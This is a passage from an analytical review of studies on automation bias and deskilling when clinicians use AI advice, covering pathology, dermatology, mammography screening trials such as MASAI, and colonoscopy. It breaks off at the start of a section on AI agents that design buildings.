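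Joint Activity Testing measures what happens when the AI is wrong. A hospital also needs to know how often the AI will be wrong about its own patients, which takes a much larger and more typical sample of cases. The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and takes expertise to run. They are building software to make it easier, so they have some stake in its adoption. They also warn against treating the results as a list of faults to fix, since no test will find every fault and a fix can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

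### Pathologists and the pull of a number

The researchers in the Lahore trials planted the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used an AI's real mistakes in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen. In each round they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

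The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know whether a sample is above a threshold, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, which applies to one common type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the other side of the threshold switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

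The AI could make estimates more accurate on average and still cause more bad switches than good ones, because most changes in an estimate don't affect the decision. Suppose one sample contains 40% tumour cells, and an expert's estimate improves from 60% to 45%. Another contains 20%, and the estimate moves from 22% to 27%. The total error falls from 22 points to 12, but only the decision about the second sample changes, and it is now wrong. The laboratory would run the genetic test on a sample that may have too few tumour cells, and a false negative could lead to the wrong treatment.

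The experts usually moved towards the AI's number without adopting it completely. Psychologists call this pull anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has been shown. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, this compromise looks reasonable but has moved a correct estimate over the threshold.

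In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although by less.

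Under the countdown, the weight pathologists gave the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. The errors in those judgements were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but with 19 cases on each side and a wide spread of results, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that hurried experts rely more on the AI is stronger. A countdown is an imperfect substitute for a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from a pile of waiting samples.

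More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which gives some support to Stein's view that expertise limits automation bias. But relying less on advice helps only when the advice is bad, and experienced pathologists may also have ignored good estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. The 560 include all the judgements in which the AI was right, so the rate among those in which it was wrong must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of a threshold even without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 switches.

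### Good advice and bad advice in the same experiment

An August 2026 experiment avoids this problem by recording each doctor's answer just before and just after they saw the AI's. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions unaided, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and could revise their own. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites the passages it finds. Its errors were its own, not planted by the researchers.

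The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 doctors improved, and only one got worse. This is good evidence that AI advice can prevent errors, even though CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best.

The study also provides the comparison that the first Lahore trial lacked. In 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors abandoned their right answer in 17 of these (35%), so the wrong advice led them into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The proportion might be higher in a clinic, since these doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may give some protection.

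The 31 out of 48 is a catch rate of about 65%, but it leaves out the questions that the doctor and CORA both got wrong. A doctor who has already made a mistake is less likely to notice one in the AI's answer, so the true catch rate was probably lower.

The doctors also rated whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer. Checking the sources protected them from wrong answers without support, but made them more vulnerable to those with misleading support. These numbers are small, and doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously, despite the instruction to judge the support separately from the answer.

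The overall benefit depended heavily on whether the doctors or CORA were wrong more often. In 171 decisions CORA was right and the doctor had started out wrong, and in 48 the reverse was true. The doctors took good advice 64% of the time and bad advice 35% of the time, so they gained much more than they lost. A specialist, however, might see 100 cases that include 5 in which only the AI is right and 10 in which only she is. If she took good and bad advice at the same rates as these doctors, she would correct about 3.2 errors and introduce about 3.5. The AI that helped most of these doctors would not improve her decisions on average, and might make them slightly worse. A more accurate AI could still help her.

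### Error rates in trials and in practice

For the same reason, the first Lahore trial is a limited guide to ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should contain a serious error. If each wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and 5% of recommendations are wrong, the average loss compared with perfect advice is 1.4 points. The benefit of the good advice in the other 95% could easily exceed that.

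But each wrong recommendation could cost more than 28 points in practice, because people tend to check less when errors are rare.

Written cases also differ from real patients in ways that could make errors more or less likely than in practice. A doctor in a clinic has more chances to catch an error, because they can examine the patient again, order a test or change course when a treatment isn't working. The doctors in Lahore couldn't do any of this, but they had more than twelve uninterrupted minutes per case, which is more than many doctors get. In the second trial they read recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT a follow-up question that might have exposed the mistake.

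Sánchez (2026) reviewed the research on AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. In one of them, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is fair about the size, but it is harder to doubt that wrong advice makes people's judgements worse, because doctors and nursing students moved towards it whether researchers had planted the errors or the AI had made them.

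Measuring the size of this effect properly would take trials with realistic error rates, which are hard to run. In the first Lahore trial, the 22 doctors who received flawed advice had 66 altered cases between them. If only 2% of the recommendations had been wrong, they would have needed 3,300 cases to see as many errors. That is 150 cases each, or about 31 hours of diagnosis per doctor at the trial's pace.

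## Breast cancer screening with AI

In breast cancer screening, researchers can study AI at realistic error rates because each radiologist reads thousands of images a year. Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and radiologists decide which women to recall for further tests. About five or six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

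Two studies of AI in breast cancer screening seem to contradict each other. In a laboratory experiment, wrong ratings from a supposed AI led very experienced radiologists to misjudge more than half of the images that received them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it, raised almost no extra false alarms and did far fewer readings.

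### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

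When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore made a large difference only when the AI was wrong, and a hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would largely miss that difference.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the falls, like the gap in the first Lahore trial, don't isolate the harm from wrong advice. Some of the suggested ratings were too high, and following them would have led to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

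The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because newer work has used a real product. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On 14 images where the AI had marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI.

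So the readers could dismiss a false mark, but they were badly misled when the AI marked nothing. Omissions are also the harder errors to notice in a treatment plan.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a small change compared with the near-halving of sensitivity. The readers probably looked at much the same places but judged what they saw differently. Pesapane, a Milan radiologist, instead concludes in the opinion essay *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted".

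### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran from April 2021 to December 2022. Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports how it worked for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

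One radiologist read each examination that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without any marks. If the score was 8 or above, they then switched on the AI's marks, which highlighted suspicious areas and gave each its own score. The AI added an extra flag to the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and a human always decided whether to recall the woman.

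| AI score | Share of women | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | one | no | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 16% | one | yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | two | yes | 208 | 14 |

The program failed to score the remaining 1%, who had standard screening. The group scoring 10 contained only 7% of the women but 85% of all the cancers the radiologists detected, which is the argument for giving those women the second reader.

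The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region, so double reading was not an independent check in either the group with AI or the group without it. Colleagues can also mislead each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

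*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reports the numbers of cancers and readings for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) adds the results of two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
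| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. Readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. Total reading time may have fallen by less, because the readings avoided were mostly of low-risk images, which are probably quicker to read. The researchers didn't time the readings, but in a German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images that an AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

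The trial's main measure of safety was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. This rate should have risen if low AI scores had reassured radiologists so much that they missed many visible cancers. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

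ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a real reduction, which goes further than the evidence. The trial shows that AI screening is unlikely to let many more cancers through than two radiologists do. It does not show that it lets fewer through.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that radiologists found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. If this difference isn't due to chance, the likely reason is that radiologists with AI found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years or not at all.

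Adding 65 such cancers to the standard group's screening results would raise its sensitivity from 73.8% to 77.9% without preventing any interval cancers. About four of the 6.7 percentage points could have arisen this way. Finding a cancer years earlier may save a woman's life, but these points don't mean that fewer women left screening with a false all-clear.

### How often the AI is wrong

The two studies are compatible partly because, as with the Lahore trials, the total damage depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the laboratory experiment, very experienced radiologists scored 36.8 points lower when the suggestion was wrong. Compared with perfect advice, that lowers their average by 11 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong and by about 0.4 points if 1% are.

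Among the first 40,000 women in MASAI, the AI gave its most urgent flag to 490 examinations, but screening found cancer in only 136 of them. The radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. Although they were instructed to recall every woman with this flag except in cases of obvious false alarm, they recalled 189 and overruled the flag for the other 301.

The main danger is that the software gives a low score to a woman whose cancer is visible on the mammogram. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, but that count leaves out any cancer the radiologists also missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers that scored lower would have been invisible to anyone reading the mammogram.

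None of these mammography studies varied the AI's error rate while keeping everything else the same. The arithmetic also depends on readers checking just as carefully when errors are rare, so the size of the protection is untested.

### Where radiologists direct their attention

MASAI's designers expected the AI to bias radiologists and tried to make the bias useful. Radiologists should be more willing to recall a woman if they know that cancer is likely, and should raise fewer false alarms if they know it is very unlikely. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested part of this idea with 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

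The original radiologists found 61% of these cancers in ordinary screening, with a specificity of 98%. Radiologists who later read the mammograms as one cancer-rich list, without AI, found 81%, but with a specificity of 67%. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the list, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that it was common and lowered their threshold for suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because the later radiologists were different people and had no real patients at stake. Still, a gap this large supports the idea that radiologists' expectations change what they report.

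The later radiologists then reread the list with an AI adjusted for ordinary screening. They found 75% of the cancers, with a specificity of 86%. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. The AI had shifted their threshold towards its own, which suited a normal population better than this one.

Concentrating attention on high-risk women may leave less for everyone else. In comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, notes that readers miss more as disease becomes rarer. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a MASAI radiologist reading only scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours, and would struggle to stay alert for that long. Interval cancers broken down by AI score would show whether radiologists paid less attention to lower-risk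 women.

MASAI tested the whole arrangement in a randomised trial, and the arrangement did well against double reading. But MASAI tested the scores, the marks, the single reading and the instruction to recall together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Gains and losses may also have partly cancelled out. If the AI led radiologists to 100 cancers that two unaided readers would have missed, but caused them to miss 24 that those readers would have found, the result would be the same 76 extra cancers.

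Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI tagged low-risk images as normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had cancer. The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI than without it. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, although the researchers adjusted for differences between readers and cases.

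Pesapane's experiment gives little support to his claim that the cheapest protection against bad AI advice is for radiologists to form their own opinion first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Both figures fell by about half when heatmaps showed the areas that had influenced the AI, but the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, so practice may have helped. The sample of six readers is also very small.

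Trusting AI too little can also lead to deaths. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and a meeting of radiologists decided whom to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled from the AI's group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled from the radiologist's group. The radiologists may well have dismissed cancers that the AI had found. Some of the images that only the AI flagged may have shown fewer signs that a human could recognise. Longer follow-up should show how many cancers the radiologists missed.

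### Following up the women

The laboratory experiment isolated how radiologists responded to bad advice, and it ended when they had given their ratings. MASAI measured the combined effects of all the advice, good and bad. Its researchers followed the women for two years, so they could count cancers that every reader had missed.

Feedback might also improve the radiologists' reading. The increase in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI, partly by seeing test results for the women they recalled. Nobody has tested this, and the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap almost completely. Those test results also only show a radiologist whether the women she recalled had cancer. A cancer she missed may take two years to appear, and by then she will have read thousands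 more images.

### Deaths, overdiagnosis and long-term use

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Fewer large or aggressive cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, which is encouraging, but those comparisons were only descriptive and based on small numbers.

The trial also can't show how much of the extra detection was overdiagnosis, meaning finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the extra cancers confined to the milk ducts were of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and these usually grow slowly. Later screening rounds could help answer the question. If AI only finds cancers sooner, the standard group should catch up as its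 cancers are found, whereas a lasting excess in the AI group would point to overdiagnosis.

Results elsewhere may differ because all the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine, one version of one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that, with AI, a Danish programme also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women and recalled 20.5% fewer women. But it stresses that such gains depend on the tool and how a programme uses it.

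Older detection software gives reason for caution. American clinics had widely adopted it by the time large studies failed to find the expected benefit. One analysis, which Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) cite in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found that the software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points.

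MASAI lasted 20 months, too short to show how years of AI use affect a radiologist's unaided skill. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage people to rely on AI too much. Before each session in the trial, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided about half the time, an accidental safeguard against losing skill. A programme that uses AI for every woman would end that practice unless it scheduled sessions without AI.

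## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

The best-known evidence that working with AI can weaken a doctor's unaided ability comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them during the procedure. AI systems analyse the video and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

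Hospitals often judge endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, by their adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28%, whether those patients had one adenoma each or five. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

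They also warn that AI may weaken the link, because many of the extra adenomas it finds are tiny. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou (2025) cites in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. But according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

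### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, in which the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

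Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Their paper suggests that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

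Bhuta, an American gastroenterologist, told the same outlet that his own rate might vary by 8 points or more by chance in such a small sample. That is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, who averaged about 42 examinations before and 34 after, but a weaker objection to the combined result. The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems, because the number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed. Those numbers were small, though, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

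### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so some of the increase replaced screening that had stopped.

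The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The fall persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and they note that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could not cover every relevant difference. Sánchez adds that the season may have contributed, since the study compared autumn with winter.

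Zhou raises another possibility. The paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If patients likely to have adenomas came more often on AI days, the detection rate on the other days would fall without anyone losing skill.

The study's figures limit how much this could explain. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. Across all the later examinations, with and without AI, they found them in 331 of 1,382, or 24.0%, which is still 4.4 points below the original rate. Detection was therefore lower over the whole later period, either because the patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown which explanation was right.

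If deskilling did cause the fall, it may also have distorted the results of the randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual in the examinations without AI, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

By December 2025 the Polish team had become more cautious. In their reply to letters about the study, they called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real. That is a fair account of what a before-and-after comparison can support, but many news reports claimed more.

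### Studies that found no loss

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more improved, while the others stayed about the same.

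The study is useful because it lasted much longer than the Polish one, but doctors also learn from three years of ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial in *Endoscopy*, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed AI systems for colonoscopy. It also wrongly suggests that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were very experienced.

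More worryingly, Henry and East noticed that the doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggested that the AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the AI to have made much difference. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed.

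The reply is fairly persuasive about the cancers, but it doesn't fully answer the point about distraction. The letters overstate another difference. They give the rates of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts were 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found. Doctors using AI found more small growths, which alone would lower the AI group's share.

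The most direct test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels in the table can't be compared directly between countries.

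| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between their patients. But the experienced doctors may still have lost some skill, because the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

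Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would suggest a lapse of attention rather than lost skill. Osmani had also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

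The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI too little to be affected by it, since it didn't improve their detection. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that most late-career endoscopists had stopped using such a system because its false alarms distracted them. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert. If reliance causes deskilling, younger doctors should be most at risk, but the limited evidence on trainees is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working independently.

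### Giving up sooner after AI help

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to a period of work with or without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments, but with 1,222 members of the public. Participants solved problems for 10 to 15 minutes, some with a chatbot that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

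In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, against 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone. But the comparison was biased, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before they had any help. The gap narrowed, with chatbot users solving 71% and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, chatbot users scored 76% and skipped 8% of the questions, against 89% and 1% for the others.

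How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores before the experiment were similar.

The results show that a short period of AI help can reduce people's effort and performance immediately afterwards. This makes the Polish team's explanation more plausible and weakens the objection that three months was too short. The results don't show that specialists lose established skills. The people who worked alone had practised on a dozen problems, while many of the others had copied answers, so part of the gap came from the chatbot users' lack of practice. Participants also earned the same for right and wrong answers, and the researchers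 tested them only once, right after the help ended. By contrast, an endoscopist has a patient to care for and has done thousands of examinations, and the AI only marks suspicious spots while she does the rest.

### Which skills a reviewer has to keep

When the AI misses a polyp, the doctor can catch the error only by spotting the polyp unaided. Checking the AI therefore requires the same skill that the AI makes less necessary.

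Suppose 1,000 patients each have one adenoma. The AI marks 900 of the adenomas, and the doctor spots 75% of the other 100, so 25 are missed. If her unaided detection falls by a fifth, about as much as in Poland, she spots only 60% of those 100, and 40 are missed. That is 60% more missed adenomas, but she and the AI together still find 960, compared with the 750 she would have found alone before her detection rate fell.

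These figures also support the argument for letting doctors lose the skill. If the AI is always available, patients are better off with a less skilled doctor who uses a good AI than with a more skilled doctor who works without one. Bhuta notes that people have lost many small skills to machines and mostly benefited. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". Doctors who put less effort into scanning each frame could put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

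The argument depends on the AI making up for whatever skill the doctor loses. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before they had it. Chance or a change in patients could explain the difference, but the result does not support the claim that AI made up for any skill the doctors lost there.

Tools can also become unavailable. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who relied on an automated system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

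Even a tool that is always available may be weak on a particular kind of case. Sessile serrated lesions are precancerous polyps that look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and the Polish study didn't count them. The researchers agreed, in their reply to the letters, that deskilling might be worse for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box could miss many of them while her adenoma detection rate stays high.

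Giving up a skill seems safer when something else can check the work. An accountant who has forgotten long division can check one calculator against another. In colonoscopy, a second AI could check the first if it missed different polyps, but if both tended to miss the same flat or unusual growths, the doctor would still need to find them herself.

Doctors who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. Scientific American also reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, which is what reviewers of AI-written code have to do. The experiment measured learning over only a single task.

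Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Alternating between the two may not be deliberate enough practice. Like the Swedish radiologists who rolled a die before each session, the Polish doctors often worked without AI. They did so in 47% of their later examinations, and their detection rate still fell. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

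Separate records are easier to introduce, but a hospital can learn little from them about any one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the change and 820 from after it. A department could collect that many in a reasonable time, but a single endoscopist who used AI for most patients might take years.

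## AI agents that design buildings

A structural engineer can check an AI's building design with a computer program, whereas an endoscopist can check a polyp-detecting AI only by finding polyps herself. The engineer's program calculates how the building would move under given loads and compares the results with the building code. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model proposes designs and only a program of this kind can accept them.

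The title plays on "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what she wants and accepts whatever code the model writes, as long as it runs. Nobody can replace an occupied building in seconds, as she can with bad code.

Jiang and colleagues assembled 3,577 building descriptions, some invented and others based on published or real buildings. They fall under six families of design code, from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. The main results cover 130 concrete buildings for which thickening the members isn't enough, and the designer also has to add a wall or a core (the stiff shaft around the lifts and stairs). Each system made 390 attempts, three per building.

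### How the design loop works

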